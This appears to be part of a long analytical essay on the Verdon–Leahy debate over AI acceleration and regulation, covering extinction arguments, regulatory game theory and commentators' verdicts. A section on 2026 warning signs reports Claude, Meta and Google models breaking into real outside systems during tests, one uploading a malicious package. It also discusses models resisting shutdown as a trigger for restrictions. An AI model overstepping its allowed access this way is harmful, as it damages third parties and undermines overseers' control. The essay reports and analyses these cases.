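Some of Verdon's later remarks make sense only if he values things other than growth. He told Hsu that he would rather die than let a world government use a single AI to control what people think, a preference he wouldn't have if he cared only about persistence. He also wants to avoid "unnecessary suffering" on the way to the future, although he denies that suffering is objective. Evidently he cares about freedom and dislikes cruelty. If he had said so plainly to Leahy, they could have discussed how much growth is worth giving up to protect freedom and prevent cruelty.

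### Whether people have to survive

Mowshowitz, like Yudkowsky, believed that Verdon would welcome machines replacing humanity. He had also written that Verdon advocated actions that Verdon himself thought would probably kill everyone. Mowshowitz was fairly confident that Verdon would accept this description, but stressed that it didn't fit most of the movement. He cited surveys in which perhaps 15% of people with "e/acc" in their online profiles endorsed such a position.

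One of Verdon's defenders thought he was relying on markets to prevent this, and called e/acc a philosophy of "alignment by default", meaning that AI will turn out compatible with human interests without special effort. Under e/acc, if an asteroid killed everyone or people stopped having enough children, it would be good for conscious machines to survive, since some consciousness is better than none. The defender added that many effective altruists have to accept something similar, because they also want to maximise well-being wherever it occurs, and some of them extend their concern to shrimp.

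Even someone who would do anything to stop the asteroid can easily agree about it. The case is harder if machines cause the extinction. The defender thought Verdon would reject that outcome because a world with less consciousness has less value. But if 80 billion conscious machines replaced 8 billion people, there would be ten times as many conscious minds. This argument for preserving consciousness in general therefore gives no reason to protect the people who are alive now.

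An optimist could instead predict that almost any advanced AI will care about other minds for their own sake. Readers of Mowshowitz's essay discussed a version in which the speaker also promises to back off if the prediction proves false, and one reader said it was close to their own view. Anyone who says this sincerely shares Leahy's concern for people and disagrees with him only about the facts. The prediction conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal and so need not be kind. Verdon's prediction that conscious machines will outcompete unconscious ones is weaker, because a conscious machine could still be indifferent to humans.

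Verdon didn't embrace human extinction in the debate, which frustrated one of Leahy's supporters. The supporter wrote that Nick Land had followed his philosophy to its conclusion and accepted that the death of all humans would be good, whereas Verdon wouldn't even consider that conclusion. Leahy apparently compared Verdon to a Fisher-Price version of Land, a reference to the toy company. According to the supporter, Verdon also spoke at some length about people's freedom to choose between building things and living as Luddites in the woods, which assumes that humans survive.

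Other accelerationists are more open about accepting that superintelligence could supersede humanity. In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, Shapira introduces an opponent who puts the chance of this at 30% and is fine with it.

In 2026, Hsu asked Verdon what he would say to someone who feels that nothing could make up for the loss of humanity. Verdon said he understood the feeling, because evolution favours creatures that want their own genes and ideas to last. But he thought people should look at this competition from the outside and see that every tribe and subculture is trying to persist, and that all of them are made of the same rare and precious kind of matter. He talked until he lost track of the question and had to ask what it was. As with friendship, he explained where the attachment came from but gave no reason to give it up.

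Verdon later gave a better answer, arguing that humans can't stay as they are. Even if people shut down every machine, their genes would go on drifting. A species that doesn't change will eventually fail to cope with a changing world, but if it changes fast, it loses what it had in common with its ancestors. Verdon describes this loss in terms of mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one thing from another. Suppose half of an ancestral population had some yes-or-no trait, and each descendant has a 90% chance of matching its ancestor. Knowing the descendant's trait then provides about half a bit of information about the ancestor's, out of a possible one bit, and it would provide none if the chance of a match were only 50%.

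Drift of this kind could make humans unrecognisable over a million years without cutting any life short. Leahy instead fears that the people alive today will be killed, and the certainty of slow change is no reason to accept their deaths.

Little suggests that Verdon wants anyone dead. He says he is trying to prevent a war between people and machines, and he would gladly upload his own mind to a computer. Mowshowitz seems to have been wrong that Verdon expects acceleration to kill everyone, since Verdon thinks civilizations die when they slow down. But Mowshowitz was right that Verdon doesn't make human survival a condition of success. Verdon told Hsu that the goal is to make civilization last as long as possible and to be impartial about it. Machines could meet that standard even after killing everyone.

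## Who should limit competition, and when

People who disagree about what civilization is for can still agree on rules that keep it from destroying itself. Verdon and Leahy spent about an hour of the debate on such rules, more than half of it in the 36-minute chapter on institutions and regulation. Both men have a low opinion of existing institutions. Leahy concludes that a civilization with such poor institutions shouldn't build very powerful technology, while Verdon thinks it shouldn't give those institutions power over technology.

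### Whether governments can be trusted

According to ML Street Talk, Verdon stressed the dangers of over-legislation and central control in the debate. He explained his reasons at more length on 4 February 2024, the day after the debate came out, in a live Twitter conversation transcribed as AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024). He asked who would keep a powerful regulator in check, and said the people who want one never have an answer. In his view, they object to concentrated power only because they and their friends don't hold it. He made this charge against both effective altruists and neoreactionaries, who belong to a right-wing movement that rejects democracy.

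Verdon's main example was the COVID-19 pandemic, which he believes biosafety research caused by accident. He said Twitter had locked his first account after he wrote that the virus came from a laboratory. Nobody has established where the virus came from, but his argument about incentives doesn't depend on its origin. He said a free market has little reason to look for new viruses, while safety researchers deliberately explore dangerous inventions, so he considers their work the greater risk. His argument leaves out the harm markets can do to people who aren't customers, such as the children poisoned by leaded gasoline.

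Verdon also argued that people already live with intelligences greater than their own. He said that he couldn't design Apple's Vision Pro headset alone but a company can, and that trade aligns the company's interests with other people's without a central authority. But courts can also fine companies or break them up. The example of companies therefore supports a weaker claim than Verdon's, that trade and law together can control a superhuman organisation.

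Leahy distrusts companies as well as governments. On Modern CTO in 2026, he complained that corporations run online dating and social media without democratic control, and asked whether Mark Zuckerberg should decide which political speech people see. Dating apps support his case because several companies compete to provide them and yet, he says, nobody likes them. Many young people now think it creepy to approach a stranger in a bar, so anyone who leaves the apps has fewer ways to meet people. The market reflected individual decisions to join, without anyone choosing the overall change in custom. However, democratic governments have done little about social media in two decades, which casts doubt on Leahy's preferred remedy of democratic control.

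Verdon had more chance to question Leahy in the chapter on what Leahy would do, starting at 1:48:43. Mowshowitz thought that Verdon asked some excellent questions and that many lacked good answers. An obvious question is why somebody who doesn't trust governments with powerful technology wants them to police it. Leahy could reply that a ban would be easier for a government to enforce than superintelligence would be to manage. In his earlier debate with Hotz, he favoured limiting computing power as a precaution, and inspectors can count chips without understanding what runs on them.

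A government that stops everyone else from building superintelligence may be tempted to build it in secret. That would give the state an AI monopoly, which is what Verdon fears most. Leahy's ban would therefore have to apply to the government that enforces it, and outsiders would have to be able to verify that the government was complying.

### House cats

When Verdon spoke of people's freedom to live as Luddites in the woods, Leahy answered with an old joke comparing libertarians to house cats, because both rely completely on a system they "neither fully understand nor appreciate", according to one listener's notes. That listener thought Leahy was only showing off to his own side. One of Leahy's supporters, who has some sympathy for libertarianism, conceded that the remark was a quip but thought the point was valid.

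The argument behind the joke is that markets need an authority that isn't itself a competitor. Someone can live peacefully in the woods because courts recognise who owns the land and police keep stronger neighbours away. Verdon's own remedy for unsafe AI, liability, also relies on the state, since a company pays its victims only because a court can seize its assets. The argument leaves open how much else the authority should do. A libertarian could accept the comparison to a cat and still want the state's powers kept small, because a cat's dependence lets a bad owner mistreat it.

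The chapter at 2:31:50 calls the choice between competition and regulation a dilemma. Competitors may be unable to limit themselves. For example, suppose two AI laboratories must each decide whether to be careful or hasty, and the numbers are what one laboratory earns.

| This laboratory's choice | Other laboratory is careful | Other laboratory is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 4 |
| Hasty | 12 | 6 |
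| Hasty, with a fine of 3 | 9 | 3 |

Without a fine, each laboratory earns more by rushing, whatever the other does. So both rush and earn 6 each, although they would earn 10 each if both were careful. A fine of 3 for rushing makes being careful the better choice either way, so neither laboratory has to pay it. Leahy sees the AI race in much the same way. Verdon would object that a distant regulator can't tell rushing from useful experiments, and that fining the wrong behaviour leaves everyone worse off.

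### The remark about violence

Leahy made his point about the state more alarmingly when he argued that society must limit competition. He apparently meant that without limits, one way to beat an opponent would be to shoot him. One of his supporters called this his "headshot comment" and described it as a thought experiment that could be interpreted as a veiled death threat against Verdon. The supporter didn't believe Leahy meant it as a threat, but thought it rude and inappropriate.

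The argument is standard political theory. The sociologist Max Weber defined the state in 1919 as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Companies compete on price and politicians compete for votes because the state punishes anyone who competes by killing. Mowshowitz explained Leahy's remark the same way, saying people can argue with words instead of bullets because they have agreed not to kill one another and armed officers enforce the agreement.

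At the time, Verdon pointed out that the remark was a mistake but showed no real concern about it, which Mowshowitz thought was exactly the right response. Later, on Twitter, Verdon accused Leahy of having called for violence, and he kept calling his opponents future terrorists. Mowshowitz told readers to watch the clip and judge for themselves. He wrote that Leahy hadn't threatened anyone or urged others to commit violence, and that the accusation was either deliberate nonsense or a sign of extreme paranoia. But he also called the remark a tactical error, because Leahy hadn't needed it, it risked stirring up more anger than understanding, and it gave Verdon an opening for the accusation.

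Mowshowitz is unsympathetic to Verdon, but his reading is more plausible, because someone who says that only law stops competitors from killing each other is arguing for law. Leahy's ban on superintelligence does ultimately rest on force, since police would arrest developers who ignored it, and that would have been a fairer complaint. But the property rights and liability that Verdon supports rest on force just as much.

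People worried about AI have faced the same accusation since. In 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that countries enforcing a treaty on AI should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. After an attack on the property of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the engineer John Alioto argued that Yudkowsky's words were violent rhetoric that had helped cause such attacks. Shapira disputed this in a debate with Alioto, *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* The alternative reading is that Yudkowsky was describing how any strictly enforced global treaty has to work. Mowshowitz again both criticised careless rhetoric among some of those worried about AI and condemned false accusations, in Don't Worry About the Vase Podcast's *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*.

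Enforcing a law inside a country is different from bombing a data centre in another country. The bombing could start a war, because there is no world government with a monopoly on force.

### Rivalry between countries

Verdon and Leahy discussed war and global competition for about three and a half minutes, starting at 1:12:47. Verdon explained his view more fully on Manifold in 2026, where he said the greatest danger was a huge gap in AI capabilities. He argued that a country far ahead of its rivals could build a working model of them and use it to control them completely. This gives him another reason to spread AI widely and keep the laboratories separate from the state, because he expects that merging them would leave each country with a single extremely powerful AI.

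Parity may deter a deliberate attack, but it doesn't prevent accidents. The Soviet Union and the United States were roughly matched in nuclear weapons at the time of the 1983 false alarm. A close race also leaves less time for safety work. A country with a two-year lead can spend six months on safety and remain ahead, but a country with a one-month lead would fall behind. Verdon's protection against domination could therefore increase the risk of an accident, while Leahy's ban could produce a dangerous gap if only one side obeyed it.

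Without a world government to impose fines, countries have to deter cheating by being able to detect it. Suppose that the laboratories in the table are now two countries that have agreed to be careful. A country that cheats undetected earns 12. If the other country catches it, both start racing and earn 6. With a probability q of being caught, the cheat expects

12(1 − q) + 6q = 12 − 6q

If q is more than a third, this is less than the 10 it would earn by keeping its word. So an agreement can hold even if the chance of detection is modest. But if a government thinks that winning the race is worth 30 instead of 12, the chance of detection must exceed five-sixths to deter it. And if it believes, as Leahy does, that superintelligence would kill the winner too, it has no reason to cheat. Governments' beliefs about the danger may therefore matter more than their ability to inspect each other.

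Leahy wants America and China to check each other's compliance, while Verdon predicts that both would carry on in secret. Inspection is easier while advanced AI requires enormous data centres and chips from very few manufacturers. Verdon wants more variety in chip production to prevent monopolies, but that would also make secret projects harder to find. Better algorithms would make them harder to find too, because a smaller data centre could do the same work.

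International agreement was still limited in late 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), six countries and ten companies promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither America nor China signed.

### "Too early" and "no plan"

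Near the end of the debate, Leahy said that civilization needed policy and better institutions. Verdon agreed but thought it was far too early for them. Leahy asked when the right time would be and how anyone would know. By the listener's account, Verdon said little more than that it wasn't now, and Leahy resorted to yelling that Verdon had no plan. The conversation then moved on to a rocket's flight path and Neanderthals.

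The listener agreed with Verdon and thought Leahy's question was one of the worst arguments in the debate. The listener wrote that people don't need to know in advance when to stop, because they can keep reassessing and act when a problem appears. Leahy's supporter replied that this fails if the first serious mistake kills everyone. The supporter thought Leahy wanted Verdon's criteria so he could either argue that AI already met them or show that Verdon had none.

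It was fair to ask Verdon what would make him start restricting AI, but he could have asked Leahy what would make him stop. In the Twitter conversation the next day, Verdon complained again that demands for safety never end, because nobody can be certain that such a complicated system is harmless. Neither man had said what would change his position. Leahy later promised to loosen the rules as scientists learn more, but that promise is too vague to answer Verdon's complaint.

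On Manifold, Verdon compared his opponents to someone who feels anxious about a water bottle near the edge of a table and wants to remove the uncertainty. He thinks they give up an enormous possible reward to feel in control. But most people would move the bottle, since they lose nothing by doing so. His case against restrictions depends on what people would give up under them, which the example leaves out.

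### Mars and the comet

The listener compared planning for dangerous AI to planning for overpopulation on Mars, a comparison the AI researcher Andrew Ng made famous in 2015. The listener argued that by the time Mars has too many people, the world will have changed so much that plans made today will be useless. Leahy's supporter replied that if a comet had a 10% chance of hitting the Earth in a hundred years, nobody would say that work on it should wait until it was about to hit.

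The comparison to overpopulation on Mars assumes that the danger grows slowly and visibly, and that people can correct it after noticing it. Settlers would arrive one ship at a time, anyone could count them, and the authorities could stop sending more when supplies ran short. Another commenter on the debate changed the story to remove these assumptions. In that version, humanity is already sending its whole population to Mars, and anyone who asks about oxygen is told that people will figure it out when they get there.

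Engineers would also have a long warning about the comet, but deflecting it gets harder as time passes. To shift its position by the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, over a hundred years, they would have to change its speed by roughly 2 millimetres a second. With one year left, the change would have to be about 20 centimetres a second, a hundred times as much. (These figures ignore the finer points of orbits.) Acting early takes little effort because astronomers know where the comet is, how it moves and which way to push it. Nobody knows this much about AI, so an early push might be in the wrong direction. Verdon could give this as his reason for waiting.

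Waiting to regulate is safe if the warning comes early enough for people to respond. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every six months and the first unmistakable sign appears at one-eighth of the fatal level. Three more doublings take 18 months, so safeguards that take a year will be ready in time. If progress is twice as fast, only nine months remain and the same safeguards come too late. Faster development therefore weakens the case for waiting unless safeguards speed up as well. This is a problem for anyone who wants to accelerate now and regulate later.

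### Warning signs in 2026

The listener offered a criterion that Verdon had not. The listener wrote that if an AI trained and told to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft instead hacked the computer it was running on, developers would probably have to slow down and work out why.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four similar cases, in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had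 also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

These cases don't quite meet the listener's criterion, because the models had been told to hack something, whereas the imagined Minecraft player had a harmless task. The victims were real, though. The incidents also partly support Verdon's claim that safety research can create the dangers it studies, since they happened in tests. But the tests didn't make the models reckless. A customer who gave the same models a similar job could have had the same result, with no researchers watching.

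The evaluation group METR examined the wider risk in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing the wrong aims was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, which supports Verdon's view that disaster wasn't imminent. But METR based its judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities, a source of safety that disappears as models improve, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

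Doubts about the methods make a reassuring result much less valuable. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and a test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches 60% of dangerous models, a model that passes still has a 4.3% chance of being dangerous. If it catches 95%, the chance falls to about 0.6%. Waiting for signs of danger is therefore a good policy only if somebody can detect them.

### Calls for regulation and the charge of capture

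By late 2026, some people building the most advanced AI were asking for limits on it. In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan that includes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, so his plan is much less restrictive than the ban Leahy proposes.

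Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Verdon made a similar accusation in 2024, when he said that safety researchers wanted laws forcing every company to have a safety department. Such a motive doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, but it is a good reason to look at who would bear the costs. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 4% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.04% at one that earns $50 billion.

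State laws have dealt with part of this problem by exempting smaller companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Verdon's student with a new idea would be exempt, but the penalty is small for large companies. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so it would rarely outweigh the advantage of rushing. California already requires published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois will add annual independent audits in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

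Congress had passed none of the three main federal AI proposals by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that all three would let the government block dangerous models. The most ambitious, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which is close to what Verdon proposed in 2023. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so they could come too late if Congress waited for a clear warning before passing it.

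The federal government has intervened in AI even without such a law. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The department allowed them back on 1 July. On Manifold, Verdon said Anthropic had brought its trouble with the administration on itself by training a model for cybersecurity. Yet the episode is good evidence for his warnings about unchecked officials. A statute with published criteria would give officials less discretion than they have now.

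Voluntary restraint hasn't achieved much so far. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Verdon could take this as evidence that pauses don't work. Leahy could reply that pauses have to apply to everyone, as he has argued all along.

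### What would count as the right time

Verdon and Leahy could have made progress by agreeing on signs that would trigger restrictions and on results that would end them. A legislature could then pass a law in advance, with restrictions that start only when an agreed sign appears, so that drafting and voting wouldn't delay them by months. The table gives some possible criteria.

| Criterion | Consequence | Position in late 2026 |
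|---|---|---|
| A model with a harmless task breaks into outside systems | Nobody trains a stronger model until investigators find the cause | Anthropic's four cases came close, but the task was hacking |
| Outside reviewers can call a model safe only because it isn't capable enough to do great harm | Its developer may not build a more capable one | METR's review suggests that Anthropic was near this point |
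| A model resists being shut down in ordinary use | Its developer withdraws it | Verdon says that current models have little or no interest in self-preservation |
| Outside reviewers find at least 95 of 100 dangerous faults that another team has secretly planted in models | Restrictions on models of that capability end | METR's doubts about its methods suggest that this is some way off |

The third criterion is based on Verdon's own comments. He told Hsu that today's models start up, read their notes, do some work and shut down again, but might want to persist if this changed. The fourth addresses his complaint that a pause would never end. To meet his objection to central control, several independent groups could run the tests, and the law could set the consequences in advance so that no official chose them.

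Leahy would object to relying on visible signs at all. He fears a system that becomes uncontrollable soon after it becomes dangerous, and such a system might behave well until it no longer had to. Testing with planted faults would help only if real faults resembled them. If Leahy thinks no test could ever be good enough, then AI should already be restricted, but he would need to tell Verdon what, short of certainty, would persuade him to lift the ban.

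## How commentators judged the debate

Verdon and Leahy never got as far as comparing tests of this kind, and commentators disagreed about who was to blame. Some thought Verdon had avoided any question that might have led to that comparison. Others thought Leahy cared more about winning than about finding out where they differed. Most of the detailed verdicts come from people who worry about AI, or from a discussion forum where that worry is common, so few of the reviewers were sympathetic to Verdon.

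### Mowshowitz's three Verdons

Mowshowitz wrote the longest review, based on eighty timestamped notes. He had attacked Verdon's ideas at length two months earlier, but he called the debate a good discussion and noted that both participants had said the same. The two debaters were on good enough terms to give a joint interview that day, which takes up about the last 24 minutes of the episode that ML Street Talk released in April.

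Mowshowitz couldn't give a single verdict on Verdon, so he divided him into three characters. One was a reasonable Verdon, whom he would be happy to work with. This Verdon "talks price", by which Mowshowitz meant that he accepts there are trade-offs and argues about how much to give up. On several questions, Mowshowitz felt closer to him than to mainstream opinion. He thought that he, Verdon and Leahy had very similar views of how the world works, and that their few differences mattered because they changed what each man would do.

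When Verdon was bold, he was still civil, but he got carried away with physics metaphors and kept moving between modest and extreme claims. He was caustic only on Twitter, where Mowshowitz accused him of lying and trolling. Mowshowitz thought the absence of this caustic side made the debate less dramatic but more fruitful.

Mowshowitz said nobody could know which of the three was real. Verdon gave a partial answer in the Twitter conversation that AlphaGrowth transcribed. He described his online activity as "memetic warfare for the betterment of humankind", meaning a deliberate effort to spread optimism through jokes and slogans. He said he was motivated partly by friends of friends in and around effective altruism who had become depressed about the future, some of whom had killed themselves. By this account he adopted the caustic character deliberately, which fits his later admission that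 he exaggerated on social media on purpose. The debate is therefore probably a better guide to Verdon's beliefs than his posts are. It may be a worse guide to the e/acc movement, because most of his followers must see far more of his posts than of a three-hour recording.

Mowshowitz was less enthusiastic within a few days. In *AI 50 The Most Dangerous Thing*, an issue of his newsletter from 8 February 2024, he told readers not to miss another podcast from the same week but left this one up to them. He still thought the debate contained important arguments, but it was long and "goes around in circles a lot", so he advised most people to read his summary instead. The two verdicts are compatible, since a conversation can be valuable to someone who studies it closely but not worth three hours for everyone else.

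### The bait-and-switch charge

Verdon and Leahy both spoke often of "bait and switch" during the debate. Mowshowitz preferred an older name for the same fault, the "motte and bailey", which the philosopher Nicholas Shackel took from a type of medieval castle. The bailey is a pleasant courtyard that is hard to defend, and the motte is a mound with a safe but uncomfortable tower. The inhabitants run to the tower when attacked and return to the courtyard afterwards. Speakers do the same when they defend a modest claim under challenge, then return to a bolder, similar-sounding claim that they would like people to believe.

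Mowshowitz thought that Verdon repeatedly won agreement to a modest claim and then argued from a bolder one, reaching conclusions he had never defended. For example, Verdon asked how Leahy's values could be anything other than growth, which implies that nothing else is worth wanting for its own sake. Yet at least once he granted that he valued other things that way too. Nearly everybody can accept that growth is one good thing among several, but only the bolder claim gives a reason to choose growth when it threatens survival. Mowshowitz noticed that Verdon would use phrases like "all we are saying is" to introduce something mild within a few minutes of claiming much more.

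At first, a speaker who honestly qualifies a claim under questioning looks much like one who is using a trick. But an honest speaker doesn't return to the bold claim once the questioning stops, and Mowshowitz reports that Verdon returned to his several times. This still wasn't necessarily a trick, because Verdon's later remarks to Hsu were also mixed, and he may never have decided how much growth matters compared with everything else.

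Because of this uncertainty, people who had suspected Verdon of welcoming human extinction still suspected him after the debate. In December 2023, one of his defenders had responded to that charge by predicting that the coming debate would clear the matter up.

Leahy faced a similar complaint, though nobody gave it the same name. The listener who took notes objected, in effect, that Leahy had defended an easy claim about deadly technologies in general and treated the hard one about AI as settled. Leahy openly believes both, but a viewer who came to hear why AI is dangerous could reasonably feel he had changed the subject.

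### Two people talking past each other

That listener placed himself between the two camps. He thought AI might become an existential threat but was nowhere near being one yet, so he considered safety research valuable but not urgent. In practice he leaned towards e/acc. He had hoped to hear solid arguments against developing AI at full speed, ideally new ones. An hour in, he found the debate "insufferable". By the end he had concluded it was mostly tribal posturing by two people who talked past each other.

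He blamed both men, but Leahy more. He suspected that Verdon had wanted an honest discussion and had come without a plan, whereas Leahy had wanted an easy win and had tried to make Verdon look evil and hypocritical. He called Leahy's behaviour seriously embarrassing for the AI safety movement. These guesses about motive are the weakest part of his verdict, because viewers can't tell from a recording what either man hoped to gain, and someone who leans towards e/acc may find it easier to think well of Verdon. His description of the debate he wanted is more useful. Verdon would state his view, Leahy would say why he thought it would kill everyone, Verdon would explain why he thought the risk was low, and they would continue until they found the step they disagreed on. They would also have started from their common ground, that both want life to continue and spread, which he thought they reached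 only near the end of the actual debate.

A supporter of Leahy wrote a long reply that came close to the opposite conclusion. The supporter wrote that Leahy was "just correct about everything he said, full stop", while Verdon made a few interesting points but was mostly incoherent or evasive. The supporter thought Leahy had spent hours looking for the points on which their disagreement depended, and that Verdon wouldn't let him reach any. Leahy's later explanation of his conditional questions supports this account of his aim. The supporter conceded that Leahy might have exposed the evasions more skilfully, and that someone who already knew Leahy's arguments might be a biased judge.

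The supporter mainly considered whether Leahy was right. The listener said he objected to how Leahy had argued, and that a performance that pleases people who already agree will convince nobody else. A reader can accept much of both verdicts, because Leahy could have been right on every point and still have failed to explain himself to a newcomer.

They disagreed more directly about whether the debate had stayed on its subject. The listener thought the subject was AI safety, which would make leaded gasoline and the false vacuum distractions. The supporter thought it was dangerous technology in general. The chapters explicitly about AI or existential risk last 14 minutes, or 9% of the 158 minutes between the start of the debate and the concluding chapter. Adding the chapters on bans, gasoline, the vacuum, aliens, risk tolerances, the F-16, and offence and defence brings the total to 66 minutes,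 or 42%. ML Street Talk had announced a debate about technology, AI policy and human values, which fits the supporter's reading better. But it also described Leahy in the announcement as a famous AI doomer, and viewers drawn by that would have expected more than 14 minutes on his main worry.

The chapter times also provide a check on some of the commentators' other claims.

| Claim | Chapter times |
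|---|---|
| Verdon took about ten minutes to respond to the question about bans (the listener) | Plausible, since the chapter lasts fifteen and a half minutes |
| An opponent can use up twenty minutes on a yes-or-no question (Leahy) | Too long, if he had the question about bans in mind |
| A direct argument for worrying about AI came only after two hours and forty minutes (the listener) | The chapter on existential risks starts at 2:37:59, but an earlier five-minute chapter deals with AI |
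| The relevant discussion lasted five to ten minutes (the listener) | The chapter on existential risks lasts just under nine |
| Verdon wasted a couple of hours (the supporter) | Chapter times don't show who was speaking or who caused a delay |

The listener's notes are largely accurate, so there is reason to trust him on the order and length of the exchanges, but not on what the speakers intended. Someone could test the supporter's claim by using a transcript to time how long each man took to answer each direct question, including Verdon's questions to Leahy.

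Reviewers also disagreed about the moderator. Mowshowitz praised him for staying out of the way and intervening well when he did, which made the contest fair. The supporter thought he should have stepped in to make Verdon answer. A stricter moderator might have saved ten minutes on the opening question, but he would have had to decide which questions deserved a yes-or-no answer, and Verdon could then have complained that he had taken Leahy's side.

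### Who won over the audience

One commentator rejected both verdicts and said Verdon had won despite making bad arguments. The commentator disagreed with Verdon, called him a world-class propagandist, and was frustrated that others on the forum couldn't see how lopsided the debate had been socially and emotionally. The commentator argued that careful reasoning works only after a speaker has persuaded the audience that the occasion calls for it, and that Leahy hadn't managed this against an opponent skilled at preventing it.

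The commentator was concerned with technically gifted viewers who were thinking of following Verdon. The commentator thought neutral viewers hardly mattered because they were unlikely to build anything. If that is right, a debater could persuade most of the audience and still lose by failing to persuade the technically gifted group.

Leahy's supporter asked for evidence and didn't get any. The most obvious source would be the comments under the video, but the supporter pointed out that Verdon's fans there wouldn't represent neutral viewers. If 100 of 1,000 viewers are devoted fans of one debater, and a tenth of them post a comment while only one in 200 of the others does, the fans write about ten comments and everyone else four or five. Nearly 70% of the comments then come from 10% of the audience. The same problem affects the forum, where the supporter's reply was popular, which disappointed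 the listener.

Nobody appears to have polled a sample of viewers before and after the debate. A poll taken only afterwards couldn't show whether the debate changed anyone's mind. If 60% of viewers sided with Leahy at the end, he could have gained or lost support, depending on how many agreed with him at the start. Even polling viewers both times would cover only people willing to watch three hours of argument between two men known mostly on the internet. A good study would recruit people who hadn't planned to watch (gifted young engineers, if it were testing the claim about them), show the debate to a random half, and compare the two halves a few weeks later.

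Only a few people reported how the debate affected their views. The listener said that his opinion on AI risk hadn't changed, but that he had become more sceptical of people who treat Leahy as an authority. The supporter said that Verdon had "utterly failed to move me". Mowshowitz thought better of Verdon's reasonable side until Verdon went back on Twitter. In these three cases, the debate changed what people thought of the speakers more than what they thought about AI. Three people who write long posts about debates are a poor sample, but the same result would not be surprising in a wider audience, because the two men spent so little time on the evidence about AI.

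### Grandstanding and the culture war

Verdon accused Leahy of grandstanding. The charge has some merit, since Leahy's announcement to viewers about entropy, his joke about house cats and his yelling that Verdon had no plan were all unlikely to get a more careful answer from Verdon. Mowshowitz defended Leahy, arguing that it made sense to examine Verdon because viewers already knew roughly where Leahy stood. He admitted that some of the questions sounded like attempts to catch Verdon out, but thought they had a clear purpose.

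Verdon also invited Yudkowsky to debate him, which Mowshowitz welcomed. Verdon then returned to memes and to accusing Leahy of having called for violence. Mowshowitz wrote that he was glad to have analysed the debate once and saw no need to do so again. Verdon had made promising arguments, but his public return to insults gave his critics little reason to pursue those arguments.

Some people on Leahy's side were more worried about Leahy. One disliked what he saw as Leahy's culture-war persona and feared it would do more harm than good. He pointed out that a small group of people still spend a lot of time attacking Yudkowsky because of a few minor faults in his manner in the 2000s, while people online mostly leave Bostrom alone. Bostrom's ideas about existential risk are just as alarming, so the comparison suggests manner has a large effect, though Yudkowsky has also argued in public far more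 often.

Another reader of Mowshowitz's review had begun to worry about tribal conflict between the two movements. He feared it would damage his own side's judgement, and perhaps later AI policy, because people in a feud stop correcting their allies. He proposed that people publicly object to bad arguments from their own side whenever they would object to the same argument from an opponent.

A third reader argued that only calm, polished speakers should represent the cause, citing the film *Don't Look Up*, in which a scientist loses her temper on television while warning about a comet. Somebody replied, in the spirit of correcting allies, that a film isn't evidence of how real audiences behave. Choosing calm speakers may still be good advice, but Leahy is now a full-time campaigner, and campaigners often need to attract attention before they can persuade anyone.

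### Other debaters and other formats

Several commentators wanted someone else to take Leahy's place. The commentator who thought Verdon had won proposed Yoshua Bengio, expecting an experienced professor to be better at keeping a hostile conversation focused on what is true, and suggested that Leahy meanwhile practise against friends who imitated Verdon's style. Elsewhere in the discussion, someone called for Verdon to debate Bengio. When someone else objected that Verdon wasn't worthy of Bengio, the first person agreed and suggested that Bengio debate Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, instead.

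Bengio had already taken part in a large public debate in Toronto in June 2023. He and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, against Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, two researchers who doubt it. That event had a fixed motion and a vote before and after, while Verdon and Leahy's debate had neither. Even so, a commentator who agreed with Bengio's side listed five ways the two teams had talked past each other. An eminent speaker and a clear motion evidently don't prevent the problem the listener complained about in Leahy's case.

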